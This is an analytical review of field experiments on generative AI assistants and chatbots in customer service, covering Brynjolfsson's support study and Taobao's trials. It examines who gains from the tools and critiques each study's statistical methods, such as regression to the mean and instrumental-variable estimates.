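Chats may also have been getting shorter before the assistant arrived. Among agents who later followed many suggestions, chats were 3.4 minutes longer ten weeks before it arrived than in the last week without it, a decline of almost 0.4 minutes per week. If that decline had continued, it would have accounted for about 3 of the 9.5 minutes saved in the seventh week after adoption and all of the 4.6 minutes saved in the twelfth. The earlier decline might not be real, since it largely disappears in the analysis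 of ordinary periods for all agents. But an estimate that changes this much depending on which later chats are used is weak evidence.

Oddly, agents also seem to have saved more time without the assistant than with it. In the sixth and seventh weeks, chats were about 8 minutes shorter during outages but only about 4 minutes shorter when the assistant was working. Learning could explain why agents still saved time during outages, but it doesn't easily explain why they saved twice as much. Customers may have happened to ask easier questions during the outages, a possibility that Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the shorter chats may also have ended without a solution. The outages are some evidence that agents learned, but they don't show how much.

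Studies of other kinds of work give more reason for caution. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people solved maths or reading problems. Those who started with AI help did worse after it was removed than people who had never had it. But the AI users had help for only about ten minutes, while the support agents had months of practice and saw how real customers responded.

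A closer comparison is a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers by David Autor and others, reviewed in *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026). AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain. A tool can therefore narrow the gap in performance between juniors and seniors while they use it, yet widen the gap in what they can do without it. The outage data are too noisy to show whether the same was true of the support agents.

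### Did the assistant spread the best agents' methods?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant learned what top agents do and passed it on to everyone else. This fits the findings that the model gave extra weight to top agents' chats, that weak agents' writing became more like that of strong agents, and that top agents gained nothing from advice based on what they already did.

Simpler explanations would also fit these findings. Links to the right documents help people who don't know the answer, and ready-made English sentences help people who find them hard to write. Both would help weak agents most even if the model had learned from average chats. The company never tested a version without the extra weight on top performers, so nobody can tell how much that weighting contributed.

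This matters for del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' claim because the AI in this study both worked alongside agents and was trained in a way that favoured the knowledge weaker agents lacked. An assistant with only the knowledge every agent already had could work alongside them without changing the skill gap.

### Could the managers' choices explain the gains?

Managers may have given the assistant first to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an instrumental variable. They replaced each agent's own start date with one predicted from the date when the first person on the agent's team got the assistant. A manager might choose one agent over a teammate because she is more promising, but both have the same team date. With this method, the estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 chats per hour.

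This is evidence against the idea that favouritism inflated the result. But the new estimate is nearly twice the original figure, so it doesn't cleanly confirm it. The method also assumes that the teams that started early weren't already improving faster than the others. And it checks only the average effect, so the gains by skill could still be misleading if managers chose weak agents for their promise and strong agents for some other reason.

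Regression to the mean may also have exaggerated the difference in gains between weak and strong agents, because a lucky quarter can raise an agent's performance ranking. The continued rise in the top third's output doesn't rule this out, since agents also improve with experience, and that improvement could have hidden a fall. But regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the larger gains among newer agents, because luck doesn't affect how long an agent has worked there.

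### Top agents and the next version of the model

The best agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though they weren't resolving more chats and the quality of their work had slipped a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of them came to rely on the assistant too much, because an adequate reply was already on the screen and writing a better one took effort.

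That may be a sensible choice for a tired agent, but the company also used top agents' chats to keep training the model. The more these agents copy from the assistant, the more the next version learns from the previous version's replies. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes how models can deteriorate when developers retrain them on their own output, losing unusual material first. A support assistant might then get worse at unusual problems, where agents often need the most help.

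Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this. Agents who joined the rollout later got a more recently updated model, and they gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had. But the rollout lasted less than a year, and the product and the questions about it were fairly stable. A major change in tax law would be a harder test, because someone would have to work out the first good answer. The assistant's design offers some protection, since it makes no suggestion when it has too little data on a topic, and agents still have to write their own replies to new problems.

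Economists have since developed more general theories of this problem. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a person who works out an answer also adds a little to what everyone knows, but has no reason to consider that benefit to others. Good AI advice reduces people's effort, and if the advice is accurate enough and people cut back enough, the shared knowledge eventually disappears. In the model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, systems that learn from local or topic-specific data robustly improve learning. An assistant for one company's software is closer to that case than a general chatbot is. Neither theory is specifically about call centres, where managers can notice the problem and pay people to fix it.

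*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) asks whether the people who produce new knowledge will still have a reason to. In the support study, the obvious remedy is to reward strong agents for original answers. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already have highly skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

### An old model

GPT-3 is far behind the models of 2026, and a newer assistant might change who gains. The best agents learn little from a model that mostly imitates them, but one that could diagnose a payroll fault better than they can might help everyone, including them. Whether the gap between weak and strong agents would still narrow depends on who is better at recognising a good suggestion. With GPT-3, weak agents could do well by accepting a reasonable reply. If a newer assistant were usually right but occasionally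 made a convincing mistake about someone's taxes, the agents who could catch it might gain more.

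## Taobao after-sales chats: a randomised test of an assistant

The support study's evidence about who gained came from a rollout in which managers chose which agents got the assistant. Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, chose agents at random when it tested a similar assistant in early 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site. *Generative AI in Action*, by Xiao Ni, Yiwei Wang and colleagues, two of whom work for Alibaba, reports the results.

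The 5,940 agents in the trial handled requests for refunds, exchanges and repairs, and questions about shipping fees. All had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average, so the trial can compare stronger and weaker beginners but can't show how beginners differ from veterans. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents for four weeks, while the other 3,045 worked without it. The data cover about 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the trial. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 24 measures from that earlier period.

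Suppose Mei has the assistant, and a customer asks about a coat he sent back for a different size. He has already talked to a Taobao chatbot, which couldn't help. In a box only Mei can see, the assistant writes one line identifying the problem (he wants to know what has happened to his exchange) and another proposing a next step (offer to speed it up). Mei can send this text with one click, edit it or ignore it. The assistant helps mainly with this opening stage. After that, she follows the company's standard procedures. Agents without the assistant have the same procedures and a searchable library of replies, so the trial measures what AI adds to fairly good existing tools.

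A chat lasts about eight minutes, and Mei usually has two or three open at once. Her job is quite different from Ana's, whose chats about payroll software took about 40 minutes.

### Small gains in speed and ratings

Agents with access used the suggestions in 22 percent of their chats. About 18 percent of these agents never used them, and 6 percent used them every time. Because agents didn't use the suggestions in most chats, the effect of using them is about four times the effect of having access.

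| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to identify the problem | 8.2% shorter | 32.3% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.2% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.18 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 1.2 points lower | 5.4 points lower |
| Share of customers back within three days with the same problem | No change | No change |

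Access raised the average usage rate by 25.4 percentage points, so the effect of use on identification time is 8.2 ÷ 0.254 = 32.3 percent. (These percentages are really differences in logarithms. The true reduction is nearer 28 percent.)

Access to the assistant saved agents about three seconds in identifying the problem and six seconds over the whole chat. They don't seem to have used the saved time to serve more people, since they handled about as many chats a day as agents without the assistant. The gain in ratings is equivalent to one customer in 24 giving an extra star, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.08 points.

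It is also less certain that the suggestions caused the higher ratings. To test this, Ni and colleagues looked at agents who had access but never used it, since their results shouldn't have changed. These agents didn't identify problems any faster, which suggests that the time saving comes from use. But their ratings rose by 0.039 points relative to the control group, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. The rise among non-users could easily be chance, because its standard error is 0.030. Still, a test this imprecise can't show that customers gave better ratings because of the suggestions.

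### Why ratings rose but repeat contacts didn't fall

Ni and colleagues think the assistant improved the conversation but did little to solve the customer's underlying problem. Ratings reflect how customers felt when the chat ended, while a repeat contact suggests that the problem is still there.

When agents used the assistant, they replied about 6 percent faster and sent more messages for each one they received. Customers uploaded 11 percent fewer pictures, wrote shorter messages and more often answered with just "okay" or "thanks". Customers who don't have to photograph a torn seam or explain the order again have an easier time, whether or not they get a refund.

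Agents also replied 8 percent faster at the end of the chat, when they were checking that the customer was satisfied. Ni and colleagues interpret this as agents becoming more proactive. However, agents' messages became longer and more varied only in the opening stage, where the AI was writing many of them. The AI seems to have supplied better text without changing how agents wrote their own messages.

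Once Mei knows what kind of problem it is, she already has company procedures to follow. But solving it depends on other people. She may need approval from the seller or another part of Alibaba's system before she can promise a refund or a replacement, so identifying a delayed exchange three seconds sooner won't get the coat shipped.

Access to the assistant didn't measurably reduce repeat contacts, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 percent. Counting repeat contacts within seven days instead of three gave a similar result. But repeat contacts are a rough measure of unsolved problems. A customer whose refund is on its way may come back to ask when it will arrive. Customers who give up and don't come back are counted as successes. Ratings are also limited, because only about 15 percent of chats got one. Access didn't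 change that share, so the higher ratings probably don't come from a change in how many customers responded.

### Gains at the bottom and losses at the top

Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. They estimate that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and reduced them by 0.28 points in the highest. The table shows the raw averages for agents who had access.

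| Agents, by earlier ratings | Rating before | Rating during the trial | Change | Chats in which they used the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | 39% |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | 3.14 | +0.26 | 25% |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | 22% |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | 18% |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | 18% |

The gap between the highest and lowest fifths of agents shrank from 1.8 points to 0.9. If the assistant caused this, it made agents' performance much more equal, partly by making the best agents worse.

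The highest fifth was also the only one whose customers came back significantly more often. The estimated increase is 4.1 percentage points if agents use the assistant in every chat, or about 0.7 points at their actual usage rate of 18 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among the most skilled support agents, so a loss at the top isn't unusual.

With full use of the assistant, chats became 15 percent shorter in the lowest fifth and 9 percent shorter in the middle fifth, but did not change significantly in the top two fifths. Every group identified problems faster, but the ranking of the groups isn't reliable. The reduction for the lowest fifth was 17 percent when Ni and colleagues averaged the data by day and 40 percent when they averaged it by hour.

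### Did the assistant distract the best agents?

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents divided their attention between chats. They used message times to measure how long agents spent away from each chat. Mei's time away from the coat customer, for example, starts when she writes to someone else and ends when she next writes to the coat customer. At full use, time away rose by 26 percent for the highest fifth of agents and fell by 31 percent for the lowest fifth.

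Top agents also took 9 percent longer to reply overall, and 17 percent longer at the end of the chat. Their customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes, but hardly more likely to come back later. Someone who returns within ten minutes may well have had another question when the chat ended. These results fit the explanation that strong agents spend longer in other chats, keep customers waiting, and end some conversations too early.

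It is less clear why the assistant would do this only to strong agents. About half of their switches were to chats in the opening stage, compared with 60 percent for the weakest agents, so they don't seem to have switched to new chats unusually often. This makes it less likely that they left nearly finished chats because a new one came with a ready-made diagnosis.

The distraction also looks too small to account for the lower ratings. Ni and colleagues estimate how ratings vary with time away, comparing chats by the same agent. Using their figure, a 26 percent increase goes with a rating about

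$$0.263 \times 0.224 \approx 0.06$$

points lower. The estimated loss for top agents at full use is 1.51 points, so time away would explain only about 4 percent of it. The same calculation for repeat contacts explains about 13 percent. These are correlations, and the time away is a rough measure that leaves out things like looking up an order. Even so, the distraction would have to be many times more harmful than it appears to be in ordinary chats.

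Ni and colleagues also test four other explanations. Taobao uses agents' past performance when it matches them with customers, so top agents might have received harder cases or worse suggestions. But the mix of problems in each fifth of agents stayed about the same, and the AI's diagnosis matched the category the agent later recorded about as often for top agents as for weak ones. These categories are broad, though. More than three quarters of the chats were about refunds, and a suggestion can correctly identify a refund request without helping to settle it.

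Overreliance is a poor explanation because top agents used the fewest suggestions. Top agents used 20 percent of suggestions that matched the problem they later recorded and 16 percent of those that didn't, while the weakest agents used 40 percent and 37 percent. Surprisingly, no group was very selective by this measure, though it counts many vague suggestions as mismatches. If bad suggestions were causing the damage, the weakest agents should have suffered most.

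A heavier workload doesn't explain the loss either. In the highest fifth, agents with and without the assistant had almost the same number of chats open at once, and the difference in chats per day was small enough to be due to chance.

The best agents took about 6.4 seconds to decide what to do with a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for the weakest, so checking the AI's work does not seem to have slowed them down more. In a survey five months later, top performers rated the quality of the suggestions slightly lower than low performers did (3.72 versus 3.83 on a five-point scale). With 93 top performers and 191 low performers answering, this is weak evidence that the best agents were more sceptical.

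### How much of the pattern is luck?

Much of the loss among the top-rated agents may be regression to the mean, because Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial and measured change from those same four weeks.

Comparing agents with and without the assistant within each fifth would correct for this, and Ni and colleagues write that random assignment gives them that comparison for top agents. But the regression they describe doesn't fully make the comparison. It estimates a separate effect of the assistant for each fifth, but it uses one set of day effects for everybody and has no terms for how each fifth would have changed without AI.

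In a simplified version with one period before and one after, let $\Delta T_q$ be the change in ratings among agents in fifth $q$ who got the assistant. Let $\Delta C_q$ be the change among agents in the same fifth who didn't, and $\Delta C$ the change among all agents who didn't. The regression estimates

$$\Delta T_q - \Delta C \quad \text{instead of} \quad \Delta T_q - \Delta C_q$$

The error is $\Delta C_q - \Delta C$, the improvement that fifth would have made without the assistant minus the improvement the average agent would have made without it. It is probably positive for the lowest fifth, because unlucky agents recover and the weakest beginners may have the most left to learn, and probably negative for the highest fifth. The averages in the table above don't remove this error, since they include only agents who had the assistant.

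The size of the error is possible to estimate roughly. Agents with access had received an average of 38 ratings each in the earlier period. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, so luck would typically move an agent's average by

$$\frac{1.8}{\sqrt{38}} \approx 0.29 \text{ points}$$

Judging from the averages of the five groups, agents' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.65. Luck makes up about $0.29^2 / 0.65^2$, or 20 percent, of the variation between agents, so each group should move about 20 percent of the way back toward the overall average. The highest fifth began about 0.8 points above that average, so its ratings should fall by about 0.16 points even without AI. That is more than half of the estimated loss of 0.28, and the same as the fall in the table.

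This probably understates the role of luck, because agents didn't all have 38 ratings. For an agent with ten, luck would typically move the average by 0.57 points, and agents with few ratings are more likely to end up in the highest or lowest fifth. Low-rated agents seem to have had fewer ratings than others, since the average was 3.46 across all rated chats but only about 3.2 across agents. That could partly explain why the lowest fifth moved so much further than the highest.

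The estimates for full use are also suspiciously large. They imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the weakest agents' ratings by 2.1 points, from 2.2 to 4.3, which is higher than the best agents scored before the trial. The average effect of use across all agents was only 0.18 points, and it is hard to believe that two lines of text at the start of a chat could help one group so much more. The estimates divide the change in ratings, which came partly from luck, by a usage rate of 39 or 18 percent, and this makes the change look much larger.

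Statisticians have described this problem in other settings. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2019), which examines the repeal of a handgun law in Missouri, warns that choosing groups by their results just before a change can bias a difference-in-differences estimate, even when the underlying trends are parallel. It recommends choosing the groups using an earlier period. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* notes that matching people on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. On Taobao, researchers could sort agents by their ratings in the first two weeks and use the next two as the baseline for measuring change, though each agent would then have only about 19 ratings in each two-week period.

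It would be simpler to compare ratings within each fifth, as Ni and colleagues have already done for workload. They also say that their results are similar when they sort agents by other measures, such as speed. This is somewhat reassuring about ratings, because a lucky run of generous customers wouldn't by itself make an agent one of the fastest.

The results for repeat contacts and time away are less vulnerable because agents weren't sorted by these measures. They aren't completely safe, since chats with more time away tend to get lower ratings and more repeat contacts. Some agents may have reached the highest fifth because they had a quiet month with few interruptions, followed by a normal one.

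The average effects for all agents don't have this problem, and neither does the finding that weak agents used the assistant about twice as often as strong ones. If using it saves everyone a similar percentage of time, access will help weak agents more because they use it more. The trial therefore gives good evidence of small average gains and reasonable evidence that weak agents gained more speed from access. It gives much weaker evidence that the assistant harmed the best agents.

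### The stage the AI handles, and who decides

The trial doesn't fit neatly into the two arrangements that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe. The Taobao assistant worked mainly on the opening stage of a chat, much as the telemarketing bot handled the opening stage of a sales call. Strong agents gained most from the bot, but weak agents seem to have gained at least as much as strong ones from the assistant, even allowing for regression to the mean. Knowing which stage the AI handles therefore wouldn't have been enough to predict who benefits.

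Unlike the telemarketing bot, Mei's assistant doesn't talk to customers by itself or determine which ones reach her. Taobao's matching system stayed the same, so the hard part of her job doesn't take up more of her day than before.

However, Taobao also divided the work sequentially. The chatbot tried to solve each problem first and passed the customer to a person if it failed. By the reasoning of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, this should favour strong agents. Agents in both groups worked behind the same chatbot, so the trial can't show whether this arrangement did. It measures only the effect of adding an assistant to a job that a chatbot had already changed.

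Taobao therefore counts as sequential or side-by-side depending on where the task begins. If it begins with the customer's first message, the work is sequential, because AI did the first part and a person did the rest, with more help from AI at the start. If it begins when Mei joins the chat, the work is side-by-side. A review that sorted whole companies into the two categories could put Taobao in either.

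The chatbot may also have influenced who gained from the assistant. If the chatbot solved the simplest problems, the remaining ones would have been those where weak agents most needed help. Without the chatbot, many of the assistant's suggestions might have been replies that even weak agents already knew. Testing this would require varying both tools, with some agents getting only the customers whose problems the chatbot hadn't solved and others getting customers directly.

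The line between advising and doing the work isn't always clear either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the technical support assistant as effectively performing part of the task, because novices could rely on its ready-made suggestions. On Taobao, agents sent the AI's text unedited in 17 percent of chats and edited it in only 4 percent. When Mei sends a diagnosis with one click, the AI has done most of that stage, and she has only decided to use its answer. That decision may still be valuable if she can spot a bad diagnosis, but her colleagues' use of matching and mismatched suggestions differed only slightly, which doesn't suggest that they were very good at this.

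So a useful description of the integration structure needs to cover at least which stage the AI handles, whether it changes the cases that reach people, and whether a person can overrule it before the customer sees the result. The Taobao trial kept the last two the same for everyone, so it can't show which of them protects weak agents. A better test would send the assistant's opening message automatically in some chats and require an agent's approval in others. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes how Taobao has since let AI run some chats itself while people monitor them.

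## Customer service in which an AI answers first and people take over

In May 2024, Alibaba introduced a system that replies to customers directly, whereas the Taobao assistant's text reached them only if an agent sent it. Workers monitor the new system's chats and take over when something goes wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of this arrangement in August 2024.

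Supervising an AI is a third integration structure, beyond the two in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' claim. The telemarketing agents took over at the same point every time, but a supervisor may have nothing to do if the AI succeeds and has to finish the AI's conversation if it fails. The telemarketing bot passed interested customers to a person, whereas Taobao's system passes along customers it couldn't help.

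### Supervising the AI on Taobao

Suppose Mei is now a supervisor. She still handles most of her chats herself, because the AI can deal only with standardised problems, which made up 5.8 percent of the chats in the data. When a customer has one of these problems, the AI starts the conversation while Mei helps other customers. She can follow the conversation on a separate screen and take over whenever she likes. An algorithm also monitors the chat and alerts her to step in if the customer asks for something the AI can't do, or seems frustrated or doubtful.

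Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise the AI for 17 days, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial. The workers had been in the job for about a year on average, compared with four months for those in the trial of the assistant.

| Chats | Length | Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | Share of customers back within seven days |
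| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible for the AI | 15% shorter | 0.41 lower | No clear change |
| Not eligible | 2% shorter | 0.09 higher | No clear change |
| All chats | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

(The changes in length are converted from logarithms, so they differ slightly from the percentages that Wang and colleagues give.)

The AI saved time, but customers liked its chats less. It is less clear whether the AI solved as many problems as people did. Repeat contacts for eligible chats rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, an increase that is statistically significant when the researchers average the data by hour but not when they average it by day.

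### When people had to step in

People took over from the AI in 65 percent of the 11,069 chats it started. To see how well this worked, Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the control group handled from the beginning.

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Customer rating | Share back within seven days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
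| Algorithm flagged frustration or doubt | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (borderline) |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Workers could rescue a chat when the AI had reached the limit of its abilities, though this took longer than handling the chat from the start. They did much worse with frustrated customers. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that this was the paper's key finding.

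However, the frustrated customers account for only a small part of the fall in ratings. Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating gives a total loss of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 estimated directly. Chats in which nobody stepped in contribute about two thirds of this (0.35 × 0.86 = 0.30). Those customers came back no more often than similar customers of human workers, so the AI may have solved their problems in a way they didn't enjoy. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication.

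The comparison for frustrated customers is also somewhat biased against the workers who took over their chats. The algorithm picked out these chats because the customer was already unhappy, and some of these customers would have been annoyed whoever answered, whereas the matched chats in the control group could have had cheerful customers. Matching on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker can't fully correct for this, so the harm done by letting the AI answer first is probably smaller than the 0.93-point loss. The selection works the other way for chats in which no worker stepped in, because the algorithm had found no sign of trouble in them. Their ratings were still 0.86 points lower.

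### Did the workers give up?

After taking over from the AI, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages to frustrated customers and 10.0 to those with technical problems. They also asked frustrated customers for less information and offered them fewer solutions, but showed them about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest the explanation is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have learned that their efforts make no difference.

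Sending one fewer message is weak evidence that workers gave up. The algorithm tended to flag frustration late in a chat, when the customer had already explained the problem and workers had less left to ask. Workers' share of the conversation was also much lower in these chats (43 percent, compared with 65 percent for technical problems), but this is partly because the AI had already been talking for longer.

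Pay could have reduced effort too. Under the new process, Alibaba paid workers for eligible chats by volume alone, and for other chats by volume and quality. This gave Mei little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming an angry customer the AI had passed to her. But the same rule applied to technical problems, so it doesn't explain why workers did less for frustrated customers in particular.

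The pay rule may do more to explain why ratings rose in the chats that the AI never touched. Wang and colleagues think supervisors had more attention to give these customers, and find that supervisors spent about six seconds less away from each of these chats. But the AI completed only 3,874 chats without help, roughly one per supervisor per working day, while a worker typically had more than 40 a day. One fewer chat a day seems unlikely to have noticeably improved all the others. Supervisors might instead have shifted their effort toward the chats where good ratings raised their pay.

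### Would supervision favour experts?

Wang and colleagues don't report separate effects for stronger and weaker workers, or for newer and longer-serving ones, so the trial doesn't show whether supervision narrows or widens the gaps between them.

This arrangement could favor either experienced workers or beginners. Mei has to notice that a chat is going badly while she is busy with three others, work out what the AI has already tried, and win back a customer who may be tired of explaining. An experienced worker is probably better at all of this. But the algorithm detected most of the problems, prompting about 81 percent of the transfers to a person, while workers started the other 19 percent. A good alert could help a beginner who would otherwise miss the early signs, much as a suggested reply helps one who doesn't know what to write.

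Chats in which workers stepped in unprompted went better than those flagged for frustration. Wang and colleagues think this is because the workers intervened earlier. It would be useful to know whether the best workers also intervened earliest. If they did, their advantage would come from judging when to take over as well as from knowing what to say, and Alibaba could reduce that advantage by improving the alarm that flags frustration.

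Supervision might also affect how people become experts. The AI takes the standardised problems, which are presumably the easiest for beginners to practise on. This hardly matters while the AI takes under 6 percent of chats, but it would if the AI took half of them. Wang and colleagues discuss a related choice between giving everyone mixed work and having specialists who only supervise. Specialists might spot trouble sooner, but they could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and would spend their days with customers already annoyed by the AI. Lu suggests giving such workers extra training, incentives and recognition.

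The system dates from the spring of 2024, and a newer model could probably complete more chats by itself. Workers would then take over fewer chats, but these might be harder.

### A shop that had nobody to answer questions

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a chatbot that a large international shopping site tested in September and October 2023. It answered customers' questions about products, prices and delivery before they bought anything. In one version the chatbot worked alone, and in another it passed unresolved questions to human agents.

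Compared with no live service, the chatbot alone raised sales by 16.3 percent, and the chatbot with human backup raised them by 25 percent. Customers in the control group got an automatic message that nobody was available, because the site kept its limited number of agents for people who had already bought something.

This baseline matters because some of the gain would have come from having anyone answer. The experiment also included a group of customers served only by people. The average sales per customer can be worked out from the published effects:

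| Service before purchase | Sales per customer | Compared with no service | Compared with people alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.69 | | |
| People alone | $1.89 | 12% higher | |
| Chatbot alone | $1.96 | 16% higher | 4% higher (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, then people if needed | $2.11 | 25% higher | 12% higher (borderline) |

The site would have got almost half of the 25 percent gain by hiring people to answer the questions. For a shop that can't afford to hire them, the 25 percent gain over no service is the relevant figure. But for a company that already has agents and is deciding whether to put a chatbot in front of them, the relevant gain is 11.5 percent, which is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

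Fang and colleagues interpret the larger gain with human backup as a sign that AI and people complement each other strongly. The figures don't really show this. If the two were complements in the usual economic sense, using both would add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Here the chatbot alone added $0.274 per customer and people alone added $0.204, while the combination added $0.422:

$$0.274 + 0.204 = 0.478 > 0.422$$

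The chatbot with human backup still did best, but it beat the chatbot alone by only about 15 cents per customer. A rough calculation from the published standard errors and group sizes gives a margin of error of about 20 cents either way, so the human backup may have added nothing.

Customers didn't seem to regret their purchases. Return rates didn't change significantly with the chatbot alone, and the share of positive reviews rose by 4.5 percent, though this increase was only borderline significant.

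### Inexperienced customers gained more

The chatbot experiment can't show which sellers gained most. It covered only products that the site sold itself, through a handful of its own shops, so there were too few sellers to compare. In the site's other AI experiments, such as one that used AI to improve search queries, smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

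The evidence about customers is clearer. Across the site's experiments, people who had bought less in the previous month generally gained more from AI than regular shoppers did. Fang and colleagues compare this with the finding that AI helps less skilled workers most. The comparison is reasonable because a person who doesn't know the site has more to learn from a good answer. But a shopper who gets advice is like Ana, who gets suggested replies, rather than Maria, who gets customers after a bot has finished with them.

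The analysis does not cover the agents who took over from the chatbot. The site randomly assigned customers, and the researchers had data on what those customers bought but not on what anyone said in the chats. It is therefore unclear whether a few excellent salespeople produced most of the extra sales from human backup or all of the agents contributed equally.

### Suggested replies after a chatbot has failed

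In the third study, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas looked at a US meal delivery company that used both a hand-over and side-by-side assistance. Some customers talked to a chatbot before they reached an agent, and during 2021 the company gave its chat agents a tool that suggested replies. Unlike the company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, it randomised the date on which each agent got the tool. The experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

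Agents with the tool replied to messages 22 percent faster. They also sent more messages, and a language model rated their writing as more informative and better at offering solutions, with the largest improvement in empathy. (The tool's developer had grown out of a crisis hotline, and its standard sequence was to offer help, apologise, acknowledge the customer's feelings and express gratitude.)

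The mood of customers who wanted to cancel their subscriptions improved notably, because the tool helped agents find out why and suggest alternatives. Mood barely improved among customers with repeated complaints, even though they got faster replies. A kinder apology wouldn't fix dinner deliveries that kept arriving late, for example. Similarly, the Taobao assistant raised ratings slightly but didn't reduce repeat contacts.

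Very fast replies could even do harm after a chatbot had failed, because customers suspected they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies helped restore their trust. The telemarketing agents probably didn't have this problem, because most of their customers hadn't noticed the bot.

The agents also seem to have become warier. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* shows that their adherence to the AI's suggestions was 1.8 percentage points lower when the chatbot had just failed to understand the customer. They may have trusted the suggestions less after seeing another AI fail, or wanted to sound more human. The analysis counts only suggestions used word for word, so some agents may instead have edited the suggestions more.

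The company randomised access to the suggestions, but not which customers the chatbot failed to understand. Those customers may have had more unusual problems or less patience. The chatbot's failure is therefore a plausible reason the suggestions helped less, but not the only possible one.

### How much more did new agents gain?

Newer agents gained more speed from the suggestions. The researchers estimate that the tool would reduce a brand-new agent's response time by 70.3 percent, and that using it was equivalent to nearly five months of experience. The 70.3 percent figure is for a hypothetical agent and comes from extending the estimated relation between experience and the tool's effect to zero experience.

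A simpler comparison in the appendices divides agents at the median of 190 days in the job:

| Time in the job | Change in response time | Change in customer sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the median | −0.44 | +0.48 |
| Above the median | −0.33 | +0.29 (could be chance) |

If the response times are in logarithms, as in the main analysis, they fell by about 36 percent for newer agents and 28 percent for the others, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the 70.3 percent figure. The difference may also be due to chance. An estimate of −0.33 that is significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level has a standard error of at least 0.128, which is larger than the 0.11 difference between the groups' estimates.

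Dividing agents into halves could hide a large benefit in the first few weeks, because it groups new hires with people who have six months' experience. The true effect may therefore lie between the two sets of figures. Both sets point in the same direction as the technical support study, though they compare agents by time in the job and don't separate experience from skill.

For the claim about hand-overs, it would be more useful to know whether newer agents still gained more from the tool when a chatbot had already failed. They might gain less if much of their benefit comes from replying faster and these customers distrust fast replies. But new agents also start out slower, so the tool might only bring them up to a normal human pace. Settling this requires a comparison that combines agent experience with chatbot failure, because the average effect of each doesn't show how they interact.

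### Happier in chat, unhappier on the phone

In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), Zhang and Narayandas asked agents at the same company to rate how happy they felt on a seven-point scale at the end of each workday. The tool was available only in chat, but some agents also answered phone calls or emails.

Agents who worked only in chat became happier when they got the suggestions, especially newer agents and those who had performed worse before. The researchers estimate that without AI, the average agent would need more than a year in the job to feel as happy as a new agent with it. In the telemarketing study, by contrast, the weaker agents felt worse. The two studies measured mood differently, one with daily ratings and the other with interviews, but they fit the idea that beginners feel better when the AI helps them during a conversation than when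 it leaves them with the hard part.

For agents who worked in several channels, the overall effect was negative. They weren't clearly less happy in chat than before, but they felt worse on days when they worked without the tool. Zhang and Narayandas call this a negative spillover and suggest that agents had come to expect the easier work. On Taobao, the spillover was positive, and customers gave better ratings to the chats that supervisors handled without AI. The two findings can both be right, because one measures how agents felt and the other measures how customers rated them.

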